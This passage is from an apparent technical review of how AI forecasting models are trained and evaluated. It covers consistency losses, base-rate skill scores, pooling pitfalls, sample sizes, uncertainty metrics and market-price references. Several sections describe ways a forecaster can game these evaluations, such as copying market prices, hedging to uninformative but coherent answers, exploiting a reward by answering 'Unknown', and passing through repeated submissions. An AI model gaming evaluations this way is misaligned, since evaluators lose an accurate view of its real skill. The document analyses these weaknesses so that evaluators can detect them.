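Yuan and colleagues tested the trained model on 1,587 questions that ForecastBench released between May and July 2026, after the smaller model came out. The Brier score fell by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. Violations fell by 89% for opposites, 90% for sets of alternatives and 83% for chains. For an event and its opposite, the typical gap between 1 and the sum of the two forecasts shrank from about 0.22 to about 0.07.

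The test covered the same three kinds of relation whose violations the loss penalises. ArbitrageForecaster's gains did not carry over to other checks, and nobody has shown whether this model's gains would carry over to others, such as conditional questions.

### Two ways to have no violations

Yuan and colleagues compared the full method with two others that remove every violation. Projection replaces GPT-5.1's forecasts with the nearest set that satisfies all the constraints. In the other, which they call zero-shot because it involves no training, GPT-5.1 is given the questions, its earlier forecasts and the list of constraints, and is prompted for new forecasts that satisfy them. The table shows results for these methods and for several variations on the full method. All changes are relative to GPT-5.1's original forecasts, so negative numbers are improvements.

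| Method | Brier score | Violations, opposites and alternatives | Violations, chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Zero-shot GPT-5.1 | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Full method without the inconsistency term | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Full method without the explanations | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
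| Ten forecasts of the same question in place of related ones | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1 in place of the trained model | −5.8% | −18% | −2% |

Projection and zero-shot both get a perfect result on the consistency measures, but one made the forecasts slightly more accurate and the other made them less accurate. An evaluator couldn't have told which was which from a coherence test. The test would also have ranked both above the full method, which was more accurate than either.

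Projection has a small built-in advantage. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who puts a candidate's chance of winning by at least one point at 0.40 and by at least five points at 0.50. These cannot both be right, and projection sets both to 0.45. If the true chances are 0.50 and 0.40, both forecasts improve. If they are 0.40 and 0.30, the first forecast was already right and projection makes it less accurate.

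Even in the second case, the total squared distance from the truth falls from 0.04 to 0.025. This always happens because the true chances are coherent, and moving a forecast to the nearest coherent point brings it closer to every coherent point. But the guarantee applies only to the cluster as a whole. Yuan and colleagues scored only the original question in each cluster, and projection can make the forecast for a single question less accurate.

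The zero-shot method has no such guarantee. It prompted GPT-5.1 for the consistent forecasts that best matched the model's judgment, but didn't include the explanations behind the earlier numbers. The model may have replaced research-based forecasts with consistent ones that weren't based on research.

### Where the accuracy came from

The lower half of the table gives less support to the idea that consistency itself improves forecasts. When Yuan and colleagues dropped the inconsistency term, the Brier score changed by only 0.4 points, well within chance, and violations still fell by roughly a third to a half. When they dropped the explanations instead, the model removed almost as many violations as the full method, but most of the gain in accuracy disappeared. The model still had all the numbers and could make them agree, but it had much less information for deciding which number to change.

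Related questions made little difference to accuracy either. With ten separate forecasts of the same question, each with its own explanation, the trained model improved the Brier score by 8.9%. Averaging ten GPT-5.1 forecasts improved it by 6.6%. Neither result is statistically distinguishable from the full method's, though the gap is wider for averaging.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that their method needs all its ingredients to improve both accuracy and consistency, and the table supports that. For accuracy alone, only removing the explanations made a clear difference. Related questions may still help modestly, since a benefit that small could go unnoticed with 1,587 questions.

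The experiment did not include a version trained without the Brier term, so it can't show how far the forecasts would have drifted with no outcomes to learn from.

### Degenerate fixed points

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, argue for consistency training well beyond forecasting. They want developers to score a language model's answers in related groups, so that training can penalise a model for changing its answer when a user reveals an opinion, or for accepting a fact and denying what follows from it. They concede that this training can lead to what they call degenerate fixed points, where a model gives useless answers and further training doesn't change it. Their example is a model so cautious that it never contradicts itself. A forecaster that gives equal weight to every possible world is another.

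Pres and colleagues propose two remedies. A developer can train for consistency alongside an ordinary objective that rewards helpful and specific answers, or add consistency training at the end and penalise large departures from the starting model. The three-term loss uses both kinds of remedy, the first through its Brier score and the second through its distance term.

The second remedy keeps a model close to its old answers during training, so a model that already hedges towards 0.5 will go on hedging. Kim and colleagues' light fine-tuning for the martingale property relied on a similar constraint.

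The effect of the first remedy depends on the weight given to consistency. Suppose the loss is the Brier score plus the squared gap between 1 and the sum of the forecasts for an event and its opposite. The earlier forecaster that sorts 100 questions into two groups has a Brier score of 0.15, and the one that always gives the base rate has a score of 0.21. The base-rate forecaster has no gap, so its loss is lower if the sorting forecaster's typical gap exceeds about 0.245. GPT-5.1's typical gap in Yuan and colleagues' data was 0.22. A forecaster that sorts the questions and is also consistent would have a lower loss than either, so the loss still favors informative forecasts overall. But training may make a model's forecasts uninformative more easily than it makes informative forecasts consistent, and a heavier weight on consistency makes that more likely.

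Paleka and colleagues suggested a training scheme that includes neither remedy. A model would learn to match ArbitrageForecaster's corrected versions of its own forecasts, much as AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned from its own search. But AlphaZero also learned from the results of its games, which corrected its judgment of positions. Forecasts about 2028 can't be corrected this way until 2028. Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* makes the same point about rewarding an AI for agreeing with later forecasts. The last forecast in the series has to be scored against what happened, or the AI would be rewarded for any predictions that agreed with each other.

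### Training on outcomes

A developer could train a model on outcomes alone and measure the effect on consistency. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) came close to that experiment in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. They used a language model to turn news articles into about 52,000 questions with short answers, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister, and added 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. They rewarded Qwen3-8B for answering correctly and for giving its answer a suitable probability, but not for consistency.

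Afterwards they ran the trained model through the ten checks on Paleka and colleagues' questions for 2028. The improvements were modest. The average arbitrage violation fell from 0.031 to 0.026, or 15%, and the average frequentist violation fell from 0.172 to 0.165, or 4%. The paper's main text gives improvements of 44% and 19%, but its detailed results for the ten checks average to the smaller figures. The forecaster that answers 0.5 to every question averages about 0.17 on the frequentist metric, so the trained model barely beats it on that measure.

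On the arbitrage metric, nine of the ten checks improved, but negation got 46% worse. This is suspicious because a forecaster that always answers 0 also fails only on negation. Training on questions with many possible answers, where most guesses are wrong, may have taught the model to give lower probabilities in general. Lower forecasts would reduce most violations but push the combined probability of an event and its opposite further below 1. They might also be more accurate if most of the events in the 2028 set are unlikely, but the violations alone can't show whether they are.

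Training on outcomes can also make a model overconfident. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, worry that a model can get a good reward on a yes-or-no question by forecasting close to 0% or 100% without evidence, and that it will learn to do this over many rounds of training. They propose extra rewards for sound reasoning and for good forecasts on related questions. For example, a model forecasting whether a candidate will win an election might also have to forecast whether the candidate will lead the October polls.

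Lee and colleagues' proposal resembles a consistency reward, but it uses the actual outcomes of the related questions, which fact-checking models would find. A model that gave every question the same number would therefore be penalized. No experiment has tested the proposal yet.

Chandak and colleagues also found that training on outcomes can produce uninformative answers. They first tried a reward based only on a version of the Brier score, which gives 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer with probability q and −q² for a wrong one. If a model estimates that its best guess has a chance p of being right, it maximizes its expected reward by reporting q = p, which gives p². For a guess with a 10% chance, that is 0.01. Answering "Unknown" with a probability of 0 gives 0, so the model lost almost nothing by not guessing, and it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of cases.

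The fix was to add a reward of 1 for every correct answer, whatever the stated probability. The 10% guess then scores 0.11 on average instead of 0.01, while reporting q = p remains the best policy. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, and accuracy rose.

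## Tests that an uninformative forecaster fails

Once questions have resolved, an evaluator can detect an uninformative forecaster by comparing its score with that of a rule that always predicts the base rate. An uninformative forecaster will at best match the rule's score. But evaluators often choose a base rate that is too easy to beat, or have too few questions to tell whether a small advantage is due to chance.

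### Language models against the base rate

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, sampled 3,000 settled yes-or-no questions from more than 600,000 on Polymarket, across nine domains, including crypto, sports, politics and weather. They gave six models the text of each question, with no news or market price, and asked for a probability. Half of the questions had settled by the end of 2024, so the answers may have been in the models' training data. The table covers the other half, which settled after late June 2025. The skill scores can be calculated from the two columns before them.

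| Model | Brier score | Always giving the base rate | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.216 | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.216 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.217 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.216 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 0.216 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | 0.216 | −0.08 |

All four Claude models beat the base rate by a small but statistically clear margin. The larger Qwen model's lead could be due to chance. The smaller Qwen model did clearly worse than a rule that ignores the question. Newer Claude versions were no better than older ones.

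Li and colleagues intended the later questions to be new to every model, but Sonnet 4.6's training data runs to January 2026. About 480 of the 1,152 later questions it answered had been resolved by then. Sonnet 4.6 still scored no better than the older models, so leaked answers probably didn't help it much.

For Opus they also split the Brier score into three terms. On the later questions, reliability was 0.012, resolution 0.034 and uncertainty 0.215. Perfect relabelling would raise the skill score from 0.10 to 0.16, leaving 84% of the uncertainty. On the older questions, Opus had higher resolution (0.048) but was less well calibrated (reliability 0.023).

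The models also made similar mistakes. The squared errors of pairs of Claude models had an average correlation of 0.75 on the later questions, up from 0.53 on the older ones. Li and colleagues think the models hedge in the same way when they don't know the answer. In the extreme case, one uninformative forecaster always forecasts 0.2 and another always forecasts 0.4. Each has the same squared error on every yes and a smaller one on every no, so their errors have a correlation of exactly 1.

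*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 questions from KalshiBench, which draws on the American prediction market Kalshi. The questions settled in October and November 2025, and 40% turned out yes. Always saying 0.4 gets a Brier score of 0.24 on these questions. Only Claude Opus 4.5 did better, with a Brier score of 0.227 and a skill score of 0.057 relative to that baseline. The other four models had skill scores between −0.41 and −0.80, worse than the −0.04 a forecaster would get by always saying 0.5.

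Scores that bad are suspicious, since GPT-5.2, the worst of the five, got 65% of its yes-or-no answers right. The prompt asked for an answer and then the probability of yes. GPT-5.2 answered no 231 times but gave a probability below 0.5 only once. It seems to have reported its confidence in its own answer, so a confident no was scored as a confident forecast of yes. Nel's other figures support this explanation. When GPT-5.2 gave a number above 90%, its answer was right about 72% of the time, but only 34% of those questions resolved yes.

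The last column of the next table gives a rough correction calculated from Nel's averages. It replaces any number p below 0.5 with 1 − p, then treats the result as the model's confidence in its own answer. For Claude, which mostly followed the instruction, this gives 0.22 instead of the reported 0.227, so the correction is accurate to about 0.01.

| Model | Times it answered no | Probabilities below 0.5 | Reported Brier score | Corrected Brier score |
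|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.227 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.339 | 0.22 |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.347 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 0.433 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.346 | 0.26 |

After the correction, all five models score close to 0.24, the score of a forecaster that always gives the base rate. That is still poor for models that could read the questions, but it doesn't show that four of them were far worse than a constant forecast.

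The models in both studies had to answer without looking anything up, and they are now at least about a year old. The best systems of 2026 research each question first and do much better. Wilson reports that on Metaculus, the team of the best bots trailed the professionals by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that AI has caught up with superforecasters, on the grounds that the human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer. But neither side thinks the leading AI systems are uninformative on questions that settle soon.

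### Skill that comes from knowing the domain

Both studies used a single base rate for all questions, which a forecaster can beat by knowing only each question's domain. Suppose 10% of questions in one domain resolve yes and 50% in another, and each domain supplies half of the questions. Always forecasting the overall base rate of 0.3 gives a Brier score of 0.21. A forecaster that says 0.1 in the first domain and 0.5 in the second scores 0.09 and 0.25, or 0.17 on average. Its skill score is 1 − 0.17/0.21, or 0.19, which is higher than any of the Claude models got on Polymarket. Yet, like the earlier forecaster that knew only two seasonal averages for rain, it would show no skill if each domain were scored against its own base rate.

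In KalshiBench, Nel lists the share of yes answers in each category, such as 12.5% for financial markets and 60% for companies. A forecaster that answered every question with its category's rate would have scored 0.224, with a skill score of 0.066, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5. The comparison is a little unfair to Claude, because the rates were calculated from the outcomes being forecast. With 13 categories, this hindsight would be expected to produce about 0.010 of the forecaster's 0.016 improvement over the overall base rate.

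Comparing raw scores between domains is misleading too. Claude scored 0.172 on elections and 0.193 on sports, so it looks better at elections. But only 21% of the election questions turned out yes, and always forecasting that rate would have scored 0.165, slightly better than Claude. For sports the rate was 35%, and always forecasting it would have scored 0.227, much worse than Claude.

Meteorologists had the same problem when they pooled forecasts from places with different climates. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine a planet with two small islands on which weather forecasting is impossible. Each day's temperature is a random draw around the island's long-run average, which is above zero on one island and equally far below zero on the other. The forecaster knows only the two climates and is asked each day whether the temperature will be above zero. In a simulation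 of 40,000 days, the pooled skill score rose steadily as the two islands' averages moved apart. The figures below come from the same set-up, for a forecaster that states the exact long-run probabilities.

| Distance of each average from zero, in standard deviations | Forecast on the warm island | Forecast on the cold island | Pooled skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
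| 1 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.91 |

Pooling locations with different climates also raised the score of real forecasts. Over 25 winters of forecasts of whether more than 5 mm of rain would fall in 24 hours, a standard score for yes-or-no forecasts was 0.415 for the whole United States pooled together. The score was about 0.28 when calculated separately for six groups of locations, sorted by how often that much rain falls there, and then averaged.

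Pooling also changes how much each place counts toward the score. In another simulation, forecasts were useless on one island and good on the other. As the good island's weather became more variable, the event became more common there and the combined score rose from 0.19 to 0.50, though the good island's own score rose only from 0.42 to 0.53. Likewise, a benchmark that pools its questions will mostly measure skill in domains where the outcomes are evenly balanced.

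Hamill and Juras recommend scoring each group separately and averaging, or choosing events that are equally common everywhere, such as a day warmer than the local median. They also advise checking that a forecast of the climate average scores zero before relying on any result. An evaluator can easily do the equivalent check for AI forecasters by running a forecaster that uses only the domain rates through the scoring program. If that forecaster shows any skill, the reference is too weak.

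However, small groups give noisy scores, and calculating a group's rate from the same questions being scored makes the reference look better than it could have been in advance. Someone also has to decide how finely to divide the questions. Elections could be divided by country, then by whether the incumbent is standing, and so on until each question is its own group and the reference is always right. Dividing by incumbency uses a little knowledge, that incumbents usually win, and it is a matter of judgment when such knowledge stops being something anyone could look up.

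### How many settled questions it takes

In the earlier example with a base rate of 0.3, the forecaster that always gave 0.3 scored 0.21, and the one that gave 0.6 to some questions and 0.1 to the rest scored 0.15. An evaluator needs more questions to tell them apart when the difference between their squared errors varies more from question to question.

| Sorting forecast | Outcome | Share of questions | Error of always 0.3 | Error of the sorting forecast | Gap |
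|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | yes | 24% | 0.49 | 0.16 | +0.33 |
| 0.6 | no | 16% | 0.09 | 0.36 | −0.27 |
| 0.1 | yes | 6% | 0.49 | 0.81 | −0.32 |
| 0.1 | no | 54% | 0.09 | 0.01 | +0.08 |

The average gap is 0.06 and its variance is 0.0438. The usual formula for the number of questions is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / (average gap)².

The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where there is none to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Here n is 7.85 × 0.0438 / 0.0036, or about 95 questions, assuming both forecasters answer the same ones. If they answered different questions, each would need about 170, because one set might be harder.

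Smaller leads take many more questions to detect. An evaluator would need about twice as many for a calibrated forecaster with half the resolution, and more still for a badly calibrated one. Claude Opus 4.5's lead over the base rate on KalshiBench was only 0.014, and the gap varied a lot from question to question because some of its confident forecasts were wrong. The variance is about 0.061, calculated from the groups that Nel published, so an evaluator would need about 2,500 questions to be reasonably sure of detecting a lead that small. On 300 questions, the lead is about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be luck.

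The calculation also assumes that the outcomes are independent. Forty questions about one election have correlated outcomes, so they provide far less evidence than forty independent questions. Failing the test doesn't prove that a forecaster is uninformative, because with 95 questions, one in five forecasters as good as the sorting forecaster would fail by chance.

### The C1 metrics

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, propose testing coherence and accuracy together. They study a model's confidence in its answers to factual questions, so the event is "the model's answer is right". Their seven C1 metrics fall into three groups. Structural coherence covers the rules of probability, faithfulness requires that wording makes no difference, and usefulness compares confidence with the correct answers.

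Two of the structural metrics use two-step questions, such as "Where was the director of this film born?", where the model has to identify the director and then that person's birthplace. The last column of the table shows how each metric scores an empty estimator that always gives a confidence of 0.5, for a model that is right half the time.

| Metric | What it requires | Needs correct answers? | Always 0.5 |
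|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization (structural) | Confidences in all the different answers to a question add up to 1 | No | Passes only with exactly two answers |
| Conjunction consistency (structural) | Confidence on the whole question = confidence in the correct first step × confidence in the second | For the first step | Off by 0.25 |
| Entailment monotonicity (structural) | Confidence on the whole question is no higher than on the second step alone | For the first step | Passes |
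| Prompt invariance (faithfulness) | Rewording the question doesn't change the confidence | No | Passes |
| Generation invariance (faithfulness) | Rewording the answer doesn't change the confidence | No | Passes |
| Calibration (usefulness) | Answers given confidence p are right a share p of the time | Yes | Perfect |
| Discrimination (usefulness) | Right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones | Yes | Chance level |

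The empty estimator can pass the conjunction metric by giving 0.5 to one-step questions and 0.25 to two-step ones. Of the metrics it still fails, only discrimination detects a lack of knowledge. Matta and colleagues measure discrimination with the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The AUROC is 1 for a perfect estimator and 0.5 for one that always gives the same confidence.

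Pooling questions with different numbers of steps can also inflate measures of discrimination. Suppose a model gets half of its one-step questions and a quarter of its two-step questions right, and a test has equal numbers of each. An estimator that assigns 0.5 to every one-step question and 0.25 to every two-step question gets an AUROC of 0.63 by counting steps. Matta and colleagues avoid this by measuring discrimination on a single set of one-step questions.

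LLaMA-3.2-3B behaved like an uninformative forecaster on a sample of hard factual questions. It got every question wrong. When asked how likely its answers were to be correct, it had a calibration error of 0.000, and the sum of its confidences differed from 1 by exactly 1 on every question. These results fit a model that gave every answer a probability of zero, which is perfectly calibrated when every answer is wrong. Its discrimination could not be measured because the sample contained no correct answers.

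Their main experiment compared three ways of getting confidences from a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. They asked the model to state its confidence, measured the probability it gave to "True" when asked whether an answer was correct, or asked the question 16 times and used the share of matching answers. The first two methods mostly produced numbers near 0 or 1. Stated confidence missed the conjunction rule by only 0.060, since confidences near 1 have a product near 1. The near-certain estimates broke the entailment rule on only 4.9% of questions and moved by 0.025 when the question was reworded.

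Repeated sampling scored worse on all three of these coherence measures. Its estimates missed the conjunction rule by 0.257, broke the entailment rule on 31% of questions and changed by 0.163 when the question was reworded. But it was the most informative method, with an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.559 for stated confidence and 0.596 for the probability of "True". Its calibration error was also lower, at 0.251 against 0.778 and 0.700. An evaluator using only the coherence measures would have picked stated confidence, the least informative method.

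A coherent model could break this rule, although Matta and colleagues say that the 31% shows real incoherence. Suppose a model is 90% sure that Smith directed a film and certain that Smith was born in Leeds. Asked where the film's director was born, it is 90% sure of its answer. When the model is told that Jones actually directed the film, it has to say where Jones was born, which it doesn't know, so its confidence falls to 20%. The metric records a violation, although the model was only mistaken about the director. The conjunction metric has the same weakness, so both metrics partly measure factual errors.

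Training can also make an estimator less informative while improving its calibration. Matta and colleagues compared a Llama model with a version trained further on human ratings of its answers. With the further training, the calibration error of the model's sampled confidences fell from 0.365 to 0.325, but the AUROC fell from 0.591 to 0.498, which is chance level. They used only 200 questions per task, so the exact figures are uncertain.

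Matta and colleagues also note that an estimator can be calibrated on a whole test and badly miscalibrated on part of it. Their extreme example is the set of questions the model got wrong, on which any confidence above zero is too high. Testing on that set isn't fair, because every imperfect estimator would fail. Choosing the parts in advance, by topic, is fair. In the example with two domains, a forecaster that always gives 0.3 is calibrated overall but wrong by 0.2 in each domain. The forecaster that gives each domain's rate still passes.

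### A bonus for sharp forecasts

Any bonus computed only from the forecasts is the same whether they turn out right or wrong. This includes a bonus for forecasts far from 0.5 or the base rate, which an evaluator might add to penalise empty answers to questions that won't settle for years. If the sorting forecaster swapped its two labels, its forecasts would have the same variance and earn the same sharpness bonus, but its Brier score would worsen from 0.15 to 0.40.

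A forecaster like the earlier random picker, which is certain of one arbitrary possible world, would get the largest bonus and a perfect coherence result. The bonus could instead depend on the question, rewarding a high forecast only where yes is likely, but then its designer would have to forecast where yes is likely.

A bonus does harm even when outcomes are available. Suppose the score is the squared error minus λ × (p − 0.5)², where λ sets the size of the bonus. A forecaster who believes the probability is q gets the best expected score by reporting

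p = 0.5 + (q − 0.5) / (1 − λ),

or the nearest of 0 and 1 if this falls outside the range. With λ = 0.5, someone who believes 0.6 should report 0.7, someone who believes 0.3 should report 0.1, and anyone who believes 0.25 or less should report 0. The score is no longer proper, and a forecaster that knows only the base rate of 0.3 does best by pretending to be more certain than it is. The Brier score needs no such bonus, since it already credits sharpness when the outcomes bear it out.

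### Counting coherence only after skill

An evaluator could instead require each forecaster to beat the domain base rates on questions that settle within months, and use coherence to compare only those that succeed. A forecaster that always gives 0.5, the base rate or equal weights would qualify only by luck.

Judging long-range forecasts by accuracy on near questions assumes that skill carries over. Alexander leaves open how far AI's success on ordinary forecasting questions extends to other kinds, starting with conditional questions. A forecaster could know a great deal about next month's elections and nothing useful about 2035, and coherence tests would not reveal this.

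This test is also easy to game. The settlement date is usually in the question, so a forecaster could research everything due within a year and give equal weight to every possible world for the rest. It would qualify on its short-range forecasts and be perfectly coherent on the others. An evaluator can make this harder by asking about the same event at several dates, so that the distant forecasts have to be consistent with the near ones. But this constraint is weak, because a forecaster that gives a 0.1 chance of something happening by 2027 can coherently give any probability from 0.1 to 1 for 2035.

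An uninformative forecaster can also pass through repeated attempts. If each uninformative entry had a 2.5% chance of passing by luck, a developer who submitted 40 independent ones would have a 64% chance that at least one passed. The evaluator has to make the passing threshold stricter as the number of entries grows.

### Distance from a market price

Evaluators can also measure how far forecasts are from a reference they trust, such as the price on a prediction market, read as a probability. This needs no outcomes, and it measures knowledge under one condition. Let m be the price, and suppose that the event happens with probability m given everything the market and the forecaster know. Then, on average,

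(forecast − outcome)² = (forecast − m)² + m(1 − m).

The last term is the same for every forecaster, so the forecaster with the smallest average squared distance from the price also has the best expected Brier score. If the price is 0.6 for 40 questions and 0.1 for another 60, a forecaster that always forecasts 0.3 has an average squared distance of 0.4 × 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.06. When scored on the actual outcomes, the sorting forecaster's Brier score was better by the same 0.06.

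Squared distance from the market price is a poor score if the forecaster knows something that the market doesn't. If the price is 0.5 and the forecaster has good evidence for 0.9, it scores 0.16, while a forecaster that always forecasts 0.5 gets a perfect 0. The market price is also a doubtful reference long before an event is decided. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 language models with Kalshi prices on 1,367 events. Several leading models beat the market well before an event was decided, but the market did better near the end. Most ten-year questions have no market.

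The easiest way to game this test is to copy the market price. Yang and colleagues gave their models the current price and some news. GPT-5, the most accurate of the five models they highlight, scored 0.184 against the market's 0.187, a difference too small to show which was more accurate. Dominus (2026) counted 527 forecasters on ForecastBench as of August 2026. Of those with enough settled market questions to test, 442 did worse than the price they had been given, and none reliably beat it after correcting for the number of tests.

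In *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), the forecasting firm Vaticinus Research criticizes the Brier score for also rewarding forecasters who repeat a public price. Over 25 rounds of ForecastBench, the firm found that leading models added almost no information to the price, and that the amount didn't increase as the models grew. Superforecasters added at least ten times as much in the one round for which their forecasts were public.

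A forecaster that copies a good market price makes informative forecasts, because they separate questions that resolve yes from those that resolve no. But the information comes from the market, and the same forecaster may have none about a question without a price. An evaluator can guard against copying by hiding the price and blocking web search, though this also stops honest forecasters from doing research. The evaluator can instead score only the information a forecaster adds to the price, but must wait until the outcomes are known.

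### Checks chosen by an opponent

The adversary that Paleka and colleagues proposed would look for contradictions, and a forecaster that gives equal weight to a sensible list of possible worlds has none. A better adversary would look for pairs of questions that an informed forecaster would answer differently. For example, it could ask for the chance of a recession next year in a country whose largest banks have just failed, and in a similar country where no such failures have occurred. A forecaster that relies only on how often recessions occur would give the same probability for both, and the adversary could penalize it without waiting for the outcomes.

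The check could also use variations of a single question. Rewording the question shouldn't change the forecast, as in the C1 metrics, but adding an important piece of news should. A constant forecaster passes the rewording test but fails the news test.

The opponent has to identify which facts matter and which way they should move the forecast. That is reasonable for bank failures and next year's economy, but for 2035 the opponent would be relying on its own untested forecasts. Like FutureSearch's reviewer, it may also share the forecaster's mistakes.

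A forecaster could also learn to respond to tone. It could start from the historical frequency, add 0.1 when a question mentions something alarming, and subtract 0.1 when it mentions something reassuring. It would move in the right direction in most pairs without estimating how much a bank failure raises the risk of a recession. To catch it, the opponent would have to judge the size of each change as well as its direction. That requires either questions about past bank failures with known outcomes or a better forecaster than the one being tested.
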